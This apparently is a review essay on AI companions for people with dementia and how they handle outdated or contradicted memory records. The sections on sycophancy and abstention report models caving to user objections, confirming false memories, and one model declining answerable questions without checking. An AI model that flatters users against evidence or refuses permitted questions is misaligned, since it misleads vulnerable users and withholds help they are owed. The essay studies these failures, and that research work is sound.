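Song and colleagues' experiment can't show that personal history is a safe subject for patients, because no patient took part and the researchers didn't make any entry deliberately wrong to see what would happen. They nevertheless write that the rise in emotional safety from 8.71 to 9.22 shows family and life experiences to be safe subjects, and that it challenges a "common misconception" that talking about personal history might distress patients.

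GPT-4o-mini rated whether the companion's wording avoided sensitive subjects and gently reassured the person. A companion could do both and still be wrong about who is alive. If Edith's record wrongly listed Alan as living, "Alan will be so pleased to see you" would sound warm and reassuring, but she might spend the evening waiting for him.

An average can also hide a single bad reply, which a family would most want to know about when the subject is something like bereavement. If 99 replies scored 9.3 and one scored 1, the average would still be 9.22.

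People who do reminiscence work report that distress happens. *Developing assistive technology to support reminiscence therapy* (Alarcão, Santana and colleagues, 2025) gathered the views of 713 informal and 67 professional caregivers. Many of the informal caregivers who answered the first survey were unsure how to respond to emotional outbursts. *RemiGraph* (Burns, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) surveyed five professional caregivers, for whom the main difficulties included the risk of triggering distress and not knowing enough about the person's background.

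Most talk about the past may well be pleasant. The danger comes from entries about painful events, such as Alan's death, and from false entries. DEMENTIA-PLAN's memory graph can record which events are painful, because each life event includes an assessment of its effect on the person. A better test would put false entries into some of the records, ask dementia specialists to rate the replies, and report the worst replies as well as the average rating.

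### How lifelike the simulated patients are

In *DemMA*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate people with dementia and compared it with simpler methods, such as giving a general model only a written description of the patient. Dementia experts rated the realism of the simulated patients out of 5. Patients that the general model produced from a personal background scored 1.80, and adding a description of the symptoms raised this only to 2.20. The specially trained model scored 3.70.

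A common fault is that the simulated patient gradually starts to talk like a fluent, polite assistant. That would make a companion's job easier, since it would face fewer half-finished sentences and wrong names than with Edith. The DemMA experts didn't rate DementiaGraph's patients, but these also came from a general model, though with confusions added to their questions, so they may have some of the same faults.

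*MEMOR-E* (2026), which describes an assistive robot for people with Alzheimer's disease, reports a small test that supports the same conclusion. A language model played patients at different stages and answered ten questions. The simulated patients with moderate impairment got 13.33% wrong on memory for events, probably far fewer than real patients would. They also did better on general knowledge than those with mild impairment, getting 3.33% wrong compared with 6.67%. A second model identified the stage correctly for about two-thirds of six simulated patients.

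Song, Wu and colleagues also compared the experts' ratings with those of three language models. The models ranked the methods in much the same order as the experts, but rated the best simulated patients between 4.15 and 4.29, while the experts rated them 3.70. The two sets of ratings were closer for the weaker simulations. If language models judge companions' replies in the same way, GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the DEMENTIA-PLAN versions is more believable than its rating of the full version as equal to human caregivers in empathy. This is only a rough guide, because rating a companion's reply is a different task from rating a simulated patient.

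### One person under two names

A knowledge graph works well only if each person has one node. Relatives and users refer to the same person in different ways, so software that builds a graph from what they write can easily create two nodes for one person.

RemiGraph, a journal for people to keep before they develop dementia, looks for duplicate entries for the same person, such as "Grandma" and "Esther". GPT-4o reads each page and picks out people, places, dates, objects and events. It then writes a short profile of each person with their name, relationship to the writer and shared experiences. The software converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. If the similarity is high enough, the software suggests a merge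 and the user decides. After a merge, all the links lead to one node and the software updates the summary.

The human check is important because relatives often have very similar profiles. Suppose Edith has a grandson named Alan after her husband. The two Alans share a full name and several family holidays, so the software might well suggest merging their nodes. If someone accepted, a single node would record both a death in 2019 and a football match last Saturday. The companion could then tell Edith that her husband scored a goal at the weekend, or that her grandson is dead.

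Undoing the merge might be hard, because once all the links lead to one node, nobody can tell which Alan each one belonged to unless the software has kept the earlier version. Burns and colleagues list tracking changes to memories as future work. It might be safer to keep both nodes and add a link marking them as possible synonyms. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a system, HippoRAG, that adds such links when the similarity passes a threshold. A caregiver could remove a wrong link without having to work out which details belong to which person.

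Failing to merge two entries for the same person also causes problems. If "my daughter" and "Ruth" remain separate people in the graph, someone may correct the visiting day on one and leave the old day, Tuesday, on the other. The companion's answer would then depend on whether Edith asked about "my daughter" or "Ruth".

In RemiGraph, the person who wrote the journal approves each merge. For a companion, a caregiver would often have to do this, and may not know whether the merge is correct. Ruth could immediately tell mentions of her father from mentions of her son, but she might not know whether two names in her mother's nursing stories belong to the same colleague.

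Burns and colleagues haven't measured how often the suggested merges are right. In one pilot, eight people without dementia, aged 17 to 63, watched short videos and wrote journal entries about them. Four got questions tailored to what they had written, and the other four got fixed questions. The tailored questions led to longer entries (277 words per video, compared with 150) and 9% higher recall scores. Burns and colleagues calculated recall by comparing each person's memory graph with a correct graph made from the video scripts, so GPT-4o's mistakes in building the graph could also have affected the scores.

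In the other pilot, the five professional caregivers watched a demonstration and rated the system 6.33 out of 7 for usefulness. They were judging whether a clear summary of someone's life would help them prepare for a session, and could not tell whether a real person's summary would be accurate.

### Newer designs

Newer systems pay more attention to time. REMORA, the memory assistant by Jawaid and colleagues, gets its facts from recorded conversations, not from caregivers, but its search method could also work on a curated record. The software makes several ranked lists of entries, including one for matching words, one for similar meaning, one for links to the people in the question, and one that favours recent entries. An entry then gets points from each list it appears in:

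points from one list = 1 ÷ (60 + its position in the list)

The system adds up each entry's positions in the different search results and uses the total to choose which entries to give the language model. This avoids comparing scores on different scales, and an entry ranked first by one search can still be chosen if another search misses it.

Suppose a nurse has added "Ruth now visits on Thursdays" but nobody has removed E2, and Edith asks whether Ruth still comes on Tuesday. E2 might rank first and the new entry second for both matching words and meaning, with the order reversed for recency. Leaving aside the list for people, where neither entry has an advantage, E2 would get 0.0489 points and the new entry 0.0487, so recency would narrow E2's lead but not eliminate it. Both entries would probably reach the model, which would have to infer that the newer one replaces the older.

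Recency also ranks entries only against one another, so if E2 is the only entry about Ruth's visits, it will rank first however old it is.

The result is better if the nurse edits E2 instead of adding a new entry, because REMORA then keeps the old wording as an earlier revision but removes it from the search results. Deletion turned out to be harder. Early versions of REMORA kept the facts, the embeddings and the links between people in three separate databases, and if a deletion failed in one of them, the software could still find the deleted fact, so Jawaid and colleagues moved everything into one database. Other companions that store facts in several places could have the same problem, and a daughter who had deleted an entry would not know why her mother was still hearing about it.

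REMORA's paper describes how to measure whether its searches find the right memory and whether the system declines to answer when it should, but doesn't yet report retrieval results. Its account of the method is also not entirely consistent, because the text describes adding points by position while the step-by-step procedure shows a weighted sum of scores.

Graphiti, a general-purpose memory system described in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, stores the dates when each fact became true and stopped being true. Edith's record could then show that Ruth came on Tuesdays until March and on Thursdays since, and the companion could answer questions about either period. DEMENTIA-PLAN's score has nothing equivalent. But even with Graphiti, a caregiver still has to tell the software that the Tuesday visits have ended.

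A companion may draw on general advice as well as personal facts. Nakata, Yasuda and Nakamura (2026), in *Conversational RAG System Using Practical Dementia Care Knowledge*, built a voice assistant that searches a book of practical tips and adapts what it finds to details such as whether family members are around. It gives a short explanation and then several things to try. So far its developers have tested it only in simulations and scripted scenarios, and they don't claim that it works clinically. If the personal details are out of date, the assistant could give bad advice, such as suggesting help from a relative who has moved away.

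Personal graphs can also help software detect when a user's account of an event differs from the record. *Personalized Graph-Empowered Large Language Model for Proactive Information Access* (2026) presents a way to do this without extra training. Its case studies found two kinds of mistake. When the user had forgotten or added an event, the language models often wrongly classified it as part of the story. They could also miss an event because the user had described it differently. Edith might talk about "my years on the wards" without using the word "nurse". The software would have to link that phrase to E5 before it could detect that she says Bradford and the record has Leeds.

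## Experiments on records that are out of date or contradicted by the user

If Edith says Bradford and the record has Leeds, software that detects the conflict still has to choose between them. A stale entry is harder to detect, because Edith may only ask when Ruth is coming and never contradict E2. Researchers have studied how language models handle both situations, mostly using general-purpose assistants and invented text. Nobody with dementia took part, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a companion would treat Edith.

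### Whether a model notices that a fact has expired

LongMemEval, a 2024 test that developers of memory systems still use, includes questions about facts that have changed, such as a new job. Its shorter version has about 115,000 tokens across some 50 conversations, according to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025). The changes in the test are explicit, but in ordinary life people often mention something that makes an old fact untrue without pointing this out.

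*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around such remarks. In one example, a user says that he cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. A language model generated 400 scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. For each scenario, the researchers placed the two remarks among unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asked three questions.

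Suppose Edith's record contains E2, and staff later note that Ruth has a new job and works from Monday to Wednesday. The first kind of question asks directly whether Ruth still visits on Tuesdays. The second assumes the old fact, as in "Since Ruth comes on Tuesdays, what should I wear tomorrow?" The third mentions neither fact, but its answer depends on the new one, as in "What shall I do on Tuesday afternoon?"

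The table gives the percentage of good answers for some of the systems. The first figure in each pair is for remarks about the same fact, such as a new flat in another city, and the second is for knock-on effects, such as the broken leg.

| System | Direct question | Question assumes the old fact | Task depends on the new fact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
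| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| LightMem, a memory system using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM, the researchers' own design using GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

The middle column is worrying for a companion because if Edith still believes that Ruth comes on Tuesdays, she will probably ask questions that assume it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most expired facts when asked about them directly, but it usually went along with questions that assumed the facts were still true. The newest models in this comparison date from March 2026, and later ones may do better. Edith's record is also far shorter than these histories, so a model may be less likely to miss the note about Ruth's job.

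Two other differences make Edith's case harder. The person in *STALE* is always right about their own life, so the newer remark should always take precedence. Edith's newer remark may be false, as when she says that Alan is late home from work. The researchers also made sure that every history contained evidence of the change. If Ruth moved her visits to Thursday and nobody recorded it, the companion would have no such evidence, and even the most capable model could determine only that E2 was old.

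### When the old and new facts are both there

Better search doesn't solve the problem. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem's search results included the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed an old fact. Even in those cases, 99.0% of the answers were wrong. The old information was the top result for 84.5% of the questions, presumably because the question repeated its wording. Earlier, when the new information arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old item in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those items for an update.

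*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) better isolated the effect of the old fact. It used 74 questions for which a store of numbered statements contained an old answer and a newer one. In one condition, the model received the newer answer and three unrelated facts. In the other, the old answer replaced one of the unrelated facts. The model received the same instructions in both conditions, including that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

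Both models answered every question correctly without the old fact. With it, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.6% right and the larger, newer Qwen3-14B got 87.8%. Every mistake was to give the old answer. This is similar to a nurse adding "Ruth now visits on Thursdays" without anyone removing E2.

The comparison may exaggerate the danger for a family record, because the old statements often matched common knowledge and the new ones contradicted it. For example, the store first named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later named Thomas Kyd. A model may return to Beaumarchais because it has read about him many times. It has read nothing about Ruth's visits, so it has no similar reason to prefer Tuesday over Thursday. Both models were also small by current standards, though a companion that runs on a home device to protect privacy might well use a model of that size.

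In a separate test, Poikarayil and colleagues gradually raised the limit on the search results given to Qwen2.5-7B from 64 tokens to 512. Its accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was always among the results. Sending Edith's whole record still seems sensible because it is short, but someone should take the expired entries out first.

### When the user contradicts the supplied text

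Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against better evidence. A sycophantic companion would tell Edith that Ruth is coming today because Edith is sure of it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a tendency to please users only partly explains this behavior. They think models give weight to almost any claim in the prompt, whoever makes it.

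They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on multiple-choice exam questions that the models could already answer. To each question they added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, which it attributed to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook or several sources that agreed. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

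All these sources changed some answers. Credible sources changed answers far more often than the user did, and the user changed them more often than a friend did. The researchers also had the user and an outside source each back a different wrong answer. When a model gave up its own answer, it chose the more trustworthy-sounding source's answer more often than the user's.

If the same holds for companions, the way the software presents an out-of-date entry could determine whether the model relies on the entry or on what the user says. "Edith's daughter says that she visits on Tuesdays" sounds rather like the friend in the experiment, and the model might side with Edith. If the same entry were presented as "Result of record lookup: visits on Tuesdays", the model would probably give it more weight than anything Edith said.

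Edith's wording could matter too. Most models were nearly as likely to follow a user who reported the result of a lookup as to follow the lookup itself. A companion might therefore accept "The nurse told me Ruth is coming today" but not "Ruth is coming today", even if Edith had misremembered what the nurse said.

These experiments are quite different from a conversation about family. The models had learned the right answers in training, whereas a companion has only the information about Ruth that somebody has supplied. Both the entry and Edith's objection may therefore affect its answers more. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not mention the disagreement.

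Shapira and colleagues found that instructing models not to give in to the user also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 across the four models above. A similar pattern appeared between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right, so rejecting the suggestion left an error uncorrected. A companion with such an instruction might rightly reject the claim that Alan is alive but also reject the news that Ruth has changed her day.

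The researchers also looked for a cause inside two small open models. In each, they switched off 1,000 of the billions of numerical weights, chosen because they supported agreement with users' mistakes. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer useful corrections from experts, reference works and tools. It may be hard to train a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes without also making it less likely to accept valid corrections.

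### Repeated objections

Edith may offer no evidence and just say "No, that's not right", perhaps several times. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often three small open models gave up correct answers after an objection that contained no information. Llama-3.1-8B did so 38.6% of the time, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B 0.8%. A wrong opinion changed more answers in a conversation of several rounds than in a single exchange, which is a concern when the user may return to the same belief all afternoon. These are older models, and they differ so much that an average would be a poor guide to how any particular companion would behave.

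Studies disagree somewhat on whether objections can also help models correct wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that objections without content made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect depends on how much a model may write. When the limit cut a model's reasoning short, giving in and correcting itself both seemed to come from a single tendency to change the answer. With enough room to reason, they behaved like separate tendencies, and correction became the larger effect.

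The second finding may be a problem for spoken companions. Designers have good reasons to want quick, short replies for someone who loses track of long ones, and they might limit the model's reasoning to save time. Letting the model reason at length before it speaks a short answer would avoid the problem but add a pause. However, reasoning can correct a mistake only if the prompt contains something to reason about. The model can work through an exam question again, but E2 and Edith's objection alone give it nothing to work through.

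### When the record is silent

A user can also mention something that appears nowhere in the record. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 questions that referred to plausible but false versions of users' memories. If a user had told the assistant about a holiday in Vienna, for instance, the question might mention a holiday in Venice. Scores ranged from 0, if the assistant always confirmed the false memory, to 100, if it never did.

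Giving the assistant a memory made it more likely to accept false claims. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5 with no stored memories, 26.8 with a simple search of past conversations, and between 22.2 and 23.4 with three more elaborate memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 without a memory and between 14.0 and 17.1 with one. An assistant with no stored facts can easily reply that it doesn't know about the holiday, but one that finds a real holiday in its memory may treat it as confirmation of the wrong city.

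This experiment is probably the closest of these to dementia conversation, because people with dementia can also confabulate plausible but false memories. But the stores held long chat histories, a language model invented the false memories, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. A curated record is also incomplete in a way that a chat history is not. Edith may well have gone to Venice without anyone writing it down, so a companion that denied the trip could also be wrong.

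Abstention is the related skill of admitting that the record has no answer. LongMemEval tests it with 30 questions that contain a false premise, according to *GRAVITY* (2026). The *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) uses conversations that discuss a subject but never give the detail asked about. Edith's record has a similar gap, since it names a city for her nursing but no hospital. *MemFail* (2026) checks for a different mistake, where a model with no information on a person answers with details about someone else. If Edith asked about her sister, a companion making this mistake might talk about Ruth instead.

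Abstention is also hard when the record contains more than one possible answer. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that interpret images and plan a robot's actions. They declined 41.3% of instructions that referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of those that could have meant more than one object. A companion for someone whose husband and grandson are both called Alan might likewise pick one and carry on. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning made the models less likely to decline, perhaps because they found ways to make the instruction work. *AbstentionBench* (2025) had already reported that reasoning models do poorly on questions with no answer.

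Some newer models have moved in the opposite direction, toward declining to answer. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models correctly reported insufficient evidence in at least 30 of 36 attempts. But GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of its attempts at one group of questions that did have answers, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions every time, although Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Satellite images have little in common with family facts, but a companion could fail in the same way by telling Edith that it doesn't know when lunch is, without having looked at E3. Tests of a companion should therefore include questions whose answers are in the record as well as questions whose answers are not.

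### Start dates, end dates and review dates

The software needs dates to keep expired entries from reaching the model, which would make most of these failures less likely. Besides the start and end dates that Graphiti stores, the software should record when someone wrote each entry and when someone last confirmed it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a timeline that records when someone asserted a fact and when another fact replaced it. When Ruth moves to Thursday, the caregiver gives E2 an end date and adds a new entry that starts on the same day. The software then leaves E2 out of any answer about the present.

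E2 can stay in the store for questions about the past. *PACMI* (2026) scores an old fact as a mistake only if the answer presents it as current.

For changes that nobody reports, the software also needs review dates, after which it stops treating an entry as reliable until someone has checked it. *MemConflict* (2026), another test of memory systems, suggests a way to set these dates by type of entry. It divides the facts about its invented users into those that stay the same (birthplace, education), those that change, and preferences that depend on circumstances. Only the facts that change need regular review, though someone should check the stable ones once. For preferences, recording the circumstances is more useful than adding a date, as with someone who dislikes company at lunch only when the dining room is noisy.

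A half-life gives a rough way to choose the interval. It is the time after which half of all entries of a certain type will have stopped being true:

chance that the entry is still true = 0.5 ^ (time since last check ÷ half-life)

If visiting days have a half-life of six months, the chance that E2 is still true after a year, or two half-lives, is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The 25% figure applies if E2 was right when Ruth wrote it, nobody has checked it since, the chance of a change is the same every month, and an abandoned arrangement doesn't come back.

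The same formula shows how often to review entries. If the family wants every entry to have at least an 80% chance of being true, the time between reviews can be at most about 0.32 times the half-life.

| Entry | Assumed half-life | Chance of being true after a year | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting day | 6 months | 25% | 2 months |
| Mealtime | 2 years | 71% | 8 months |
| A relative's address | 10 years | 93% | About 3 years |

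All the half-lives here are invented, because care research has only studied everyday preferences over weeks at most and doesn't supply real ones. A service with a few hundred users could estimate its own by counting how many visiting days had changed at each review. The assumption of a steady rate of change is also doubtful, because changes tend to come in bursts, for example when Ruth starts a job or Edith moves to another floor. Events like these should trigger an immediate review.

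The software shouldn't rely on a half-life for medicines and allergies, because an 80% chance of being right is far too low for a dose. It should take the information from the current prescription or leave the subject to staff.

### Showing the model an entry's age and author

The software can also pass the dates on to the model. The prompt would then contain something like "Ruth visits on Tuesdays; written by Ruth 12 months ago; not confirmed since; review overdue". The software should calculate each record's age so that the model doesn't have to.

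The evidence for labelling entries that may be out of date is indirect. In one experiment, Shapira and colleagues told models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. However, the experiment did not vary the age of the information, and Poikarayil and colleagues' models made mistakes even with clear instructions about which statement was newer. A label is therefore worth adding when an entry's status is uncertain, but if a caregiver has confirmed that an entry has expired, removing it from the prompt is safer.

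Labels can also be lost before the answer reaches the user. Jawaid and colleagues give their memory assistant, REMORA, a second prompt that rewrites the answer in as few words as possible and removes details the user didn't ask for. This is reasonable for speech, and the prompt does ask for accuracy, but it might well shorten "Ruth usually came on Tuesdays, though that note is a year old" to "Ruth comes on Tuesdays".

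CUPMEM, designed by Chao and colleagues, mostly deals with outdated entries when new information comes in, before any question arrives. A language model compares the new information with the old entries it might affect, including entries on other subjects. It keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current position as unknown. The model that writes the reply then treats only active entries as current. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 8.7% to 68.0% and helped most with questions that assumed an old fact. On tasks that depended on the new fact, CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so blocking an old fact doesn't ensure that the model will use the new one. The same team designed both CUPMEM and the test, and CUPMEM might do less well on other researchers' scenarios.

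The "unknown" status is useful for Edith because the companion can then avoid naming a day. But CUPMEM lets a model retire entries based on what the user says, so with Edith it could retire the entry about Alan's death. In a curated record, the software could use the same comparison to list doubtful entries for a person to check.

### Asking a caregiver to reconfirm

When an entry reaches its review date, the software can send a question to the caregiver most likely to know the answer. For E2, it would ask Ruth, "Do you still visit on Tuesdays?" If she says yes, the software records her name and the date and starts a new interval. If she says no, it asks for the new day, ends the old entry and creates another. If she doesn't reply, the software marks the entry as unknown, and the companion stops giving it as a definite answer. Caregivers will probably think more carefully about a question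 on one fact than about a request to review the whole record.

The software could also ask Edith, and it needs a way to choose whom to ask. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) tested a similar choice in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*. They gave models a fact from an earlier conversation and a new situation, and the model had to save the fact, use it only this once, check it against an outside source or ask the user. For example, the model should check a restaurant's opening hours, but ask the user what "make it like last time" means.

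Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a short set of rules, chose correctly in 84.3% of 70 cases. It recognised all 18 cases that needed an outside check but only eight of the 12 that needed a question to the user. Without the rules, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B recognised none of the 12. Sonnet's accuracy without the rules was 81.4% when it named its choice, but 52.9% when it had to select a software tool instead. Twelve cases are too few for firm conclusions about when models ask the user.

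The test assumes that users are the best authority on what they want and on conflicts between things they have said. Edith is still the best authority on whether she would like tea or a walk, but not on Ruth's timetable, so a companion also needs the option of asking a caregiver, which Li and colleagues didn't include.

### Choosing between the entry and the user

Edith and the record disagree, and a caregiver may not reply until the evening. Until then, the chance that each is right depends on how reliable each normally is for that kind of fact. Suppose that entries are right 90% of the time and Edith's recall is right 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of them is right in this case.

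- The entry is right and Edith is wrong: 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36
- The entry is wrong and Edith is right: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

The first possibility accounts for 0.36 out of 0.42, so the record is right about 86% of the time. Now put E2 in its place, a year old and with a 25% chance of still being true:

- The entry is right and Edith is wrong: 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10
- The entry is wrong and Edith is right: 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

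When Edith and the record disagree, the record is now right in about 18% of cases (0.10 out of 0.55). Edith's memory has not improved, but the entry is older. Under these assumptions, Edith is more likely to be right than the record once the entry's reliability falls below hers. For a visiting day that was certainly correct at first, that happens after about four and a half months.

These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. Edith and the record could both be wrong, for example if she says Thursday, the record has Tuesday and Ruth now comes on Friday. If two wrong answers always differed, then in the second example the record would be right in 12% of disagreements, Edith in 53%, and neither in 35%. The sources are also not independent if one depends on the other. If Mark's story about Leeds came from Edith, it might repeat a mistake she once made. Finally, the 60% figure can't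 be right for every subject. If Edith were 90% reliable about where she nursed and Mark's second-hand entry were 60% reliable, the record would be right in only 14% of disagreements.

Suppose half of the disagreements were like the first example and half like the second. A companion that always trusted the record would then be right in 52% of them, and one that always trusted Edith would be right in 48%. A companion that chose the more reliable source for each entry would be right in 84%.

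Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this for conflicts between supplied text and a model's own knowledge. If a method ignores how often the text is reliable, its average score changes linearly with that reliability, from its score when the text is wrong to its score when the text is right. A method that takes reliability into account can do at least as well at every level of reliability, and does better wherever the first method's choice isn't the best one.

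One study tested thirteen methods on questions about public facts, changing only whether the text supplied with each question was right. The score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen3.5 model, methods that followed the text or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the text was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. The researchers' own system, which was given the true share of reliable texts, beat the best of the other methods by up to 26 points. It also outperformed two other methods on ClashEval, a 2024 test of the same kind of conflict.

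Their software wouldn't help Edith directly, because it draws on what the model already knows, and its advantage disappeared when the model didn't know the subject. But their argument about fixed rules applies to any two sources, including a record and a person, and so does their finding that the size of a disagreement doesn't show which side is right. Edith's insistence shows the companion that there is a conflict, but it is evidence that she is right only if she tends to insist more when she is right, and with memory loss she may not.

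Existing designs contain fixed rules. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a general-purpose voice assistant that gives the user's current statement priority over an older memory, and that can learn lasting facts about a user only after several sessions have supported them. Both rules are sensible for most people. With Edith, the first would make the assistant treat Alan as alive, although he is dead, whenever she mentioned him in the present tense. The second would store this as a lasting fact if she did so every evening. In DEMENTIA-PLAN's test data, by contrast, any mismatch with the record counts as the patient's mistake.

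Sometimes the available information doesn't favour either side of a conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) separates conflicts caused by outdated information from differences of opinion, because the two call for different answers. For *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 conflicts in personal information that could not be settled from the evidence given, 227 of them between sources. In one, a written policy and a verbal exception give different instructions for an insurance claim. Five models were better at recognising such conflicts than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question. When memory systems first had to extract the facts from conversations, they often kept the subject but not who had said it or when. Without those details, a companion would have no basis for estimating how reliable either side was.

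The companion should sometimes act on the less likely answer, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Pham and Tran's scoring treats every mistake as equally bad, so their rule is to commit to an answer once it is more than 50% likely to be right. That rule is tolerable for a visiting day, where a mistake may leave Edith waiting at the window for an afternoon. But if she says that she isn't allergic to penicillin, the companion should still treat the allergy recorded in E4 as real, even if the entry is old and she is probably right, because a needless precaution does much less harm than an allergic reaction.

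## How to reply when the person and the record disagree

The record that Alan died in 2019 is almost certainly right, but when Edith asks what time he will be home, the companion still has to choose a reply. It could tell her he is dead, ask her about him, suggest some music, or say he'll be back later. Relatives and care staff face the same choice, and they disagree about what to do.

*What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) reports the conclusions of an inquiry into this question that the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, held between 2014 and 2016. A panel of 21 people, including two with dementia and two family carers, met ten times and heard 18 expert witnesses. The panel arranged the possible replies on a scale: telling the whole truth, looking for another meaning in what the person says, distracting, going along with the belief, and lying. It advised carers to start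 as close to the whole truth as they can and to move along the scale only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. The inquiry gathered experience and opinion and did not run a trial. Some of the approaches on the scale have been tested in trials, though these are mostly small and old.

### Supplying the facts

Reality orientation means repeatedly giving someone correct information about the time, the place and the people around them. Researchers have mostly tested it in classes. *WITHDRAWN: Reality orientation for dementia* (2007), from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined six randomised trials with 125 people. Cognition and behaviour both improved significantly compared with the control groups. Cochrane withdrew the review because it was reorganising its reviews of psychological treatments and moved the subject into a new one.

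In *Reality Orientation Therapy Benefits Cognition in Older People With Dementia*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2018) later reviewed 11 trials and found that cognition improved with at least 600 minutes of sessions. The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. A review of treatments for agitation and related symptoms, *The Hyperactivity–Impulsivity–Irritiability–Disinhibition–Aggression–Agitation Domain in Alzheimer’s Disease*, reports mild, short-term gains in cognition but no significant reduction in behavioural and psychological symptoms overall. It adds that classes often excluded people who were aggressive or wandered, so the trials provide little evidence about the users most likely to react badly to a correction.

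Telling a woman that her husband is dead is also very different from teaching a class about the date and the weather, so better memory test scores after such a class don't show that she would benefit from the news. Both reviews mention that delivering facts mechanically may increase agitation, or harm mood and self-esteem if the person constantly has to relearn the same things. A companion that reads out E1 every time Edith mentions Alan would be delivering facts in this way. Reality orientation also assumes that the facts are right. With E2 in the record, the companion would teach Edith the wrong day.

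### Answering the feeling, or changing the subject

Validation means accepting that an experience is real to the person and responding to the emotion in it. The social worker would focus on what Edith feels when she asks about Alan, rather than on whether he is coming. Naomi Feil developed validation as a therapy between 1963 and 1980, and many carers now use the general idea without the full method.

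Cochrane's *No new evidence of the efficacy of validation therapy* found three randomised trials with 116 people, of whom only 42 received validation. The trials were too different to combine. In one, behaviour after six weeks was better with validation than with usual care (P = .0007). In another, depression after 12 months was lower with validation than with ordinary social contact (P = .04). Both results counted only the people who finished the trial, and the other comparisons showed no significant differences. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether validation works. They searched for trials in August 2005, so the review doesn't cover anything published since.

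If validation is hardly better than social contact, much of its benefit may come from somebody sitting with the person and listening, which a smart speaker can only partly imitate.

Validation doesn't require saying anything false. Kirtley and Williamson use the example of Nora, a care-home resident who asks where her dead husband, John, is. A carer looking for another meaning in her question might ask her to talk about him and how they met. This may start a pleasant conversation and show whether she wants John himself or something she associates with him, such as a hug or a chat over dinner about the children.

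Redirection, which the inquiry's scale calls distraction, moves the person on to something else. A carer who knows that Nora loves flowers might say she isn't sure about John and offer to show Nora the new tulips. The panel regarded this as a temporary measure, because whatever made Nora ask is still there afterwards. Redirection also works better when the carer knows something about the person, since an offer of tea and classical music could make things worse for somebody who drinks coffee and likes heavy metal. This is one of the better uses of a curated record, because the companion can learn that Edith likes to talk about nursing even from an entry that names the wrong city.

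### Untruths told to spare distress

Most care staff have told residents something untrue. James, Wood-Mitchell and colleagues (2006) surveyed nurses and care staff for *Lying to people with dementia*, and Hughes (2021), in *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, reports that 96% of them had done so. A member of the inquiry panel put the figure for professional carers at 98%. Culley, Barber and colleagues (2013) sent a survey to 76 psychiatrists in north-east England for *Therapeutic lying in dementia care*, and 29 replied. Twenty of them had lied to someone who lacked capacity because they judged it to be in the person's best interests, and 19 had approved of carers doing so. Psychiatrists with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

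These figures show that lying is common, but not how often each person does it or whether it helps. "Lying" can also mean several things. *Lying in dementia care* (Elvish and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier division into going along with a misperception, withholding the truth, little white lies, and tricks. A nurse who has only ever kept quiet about a death might therefore still report having lied.

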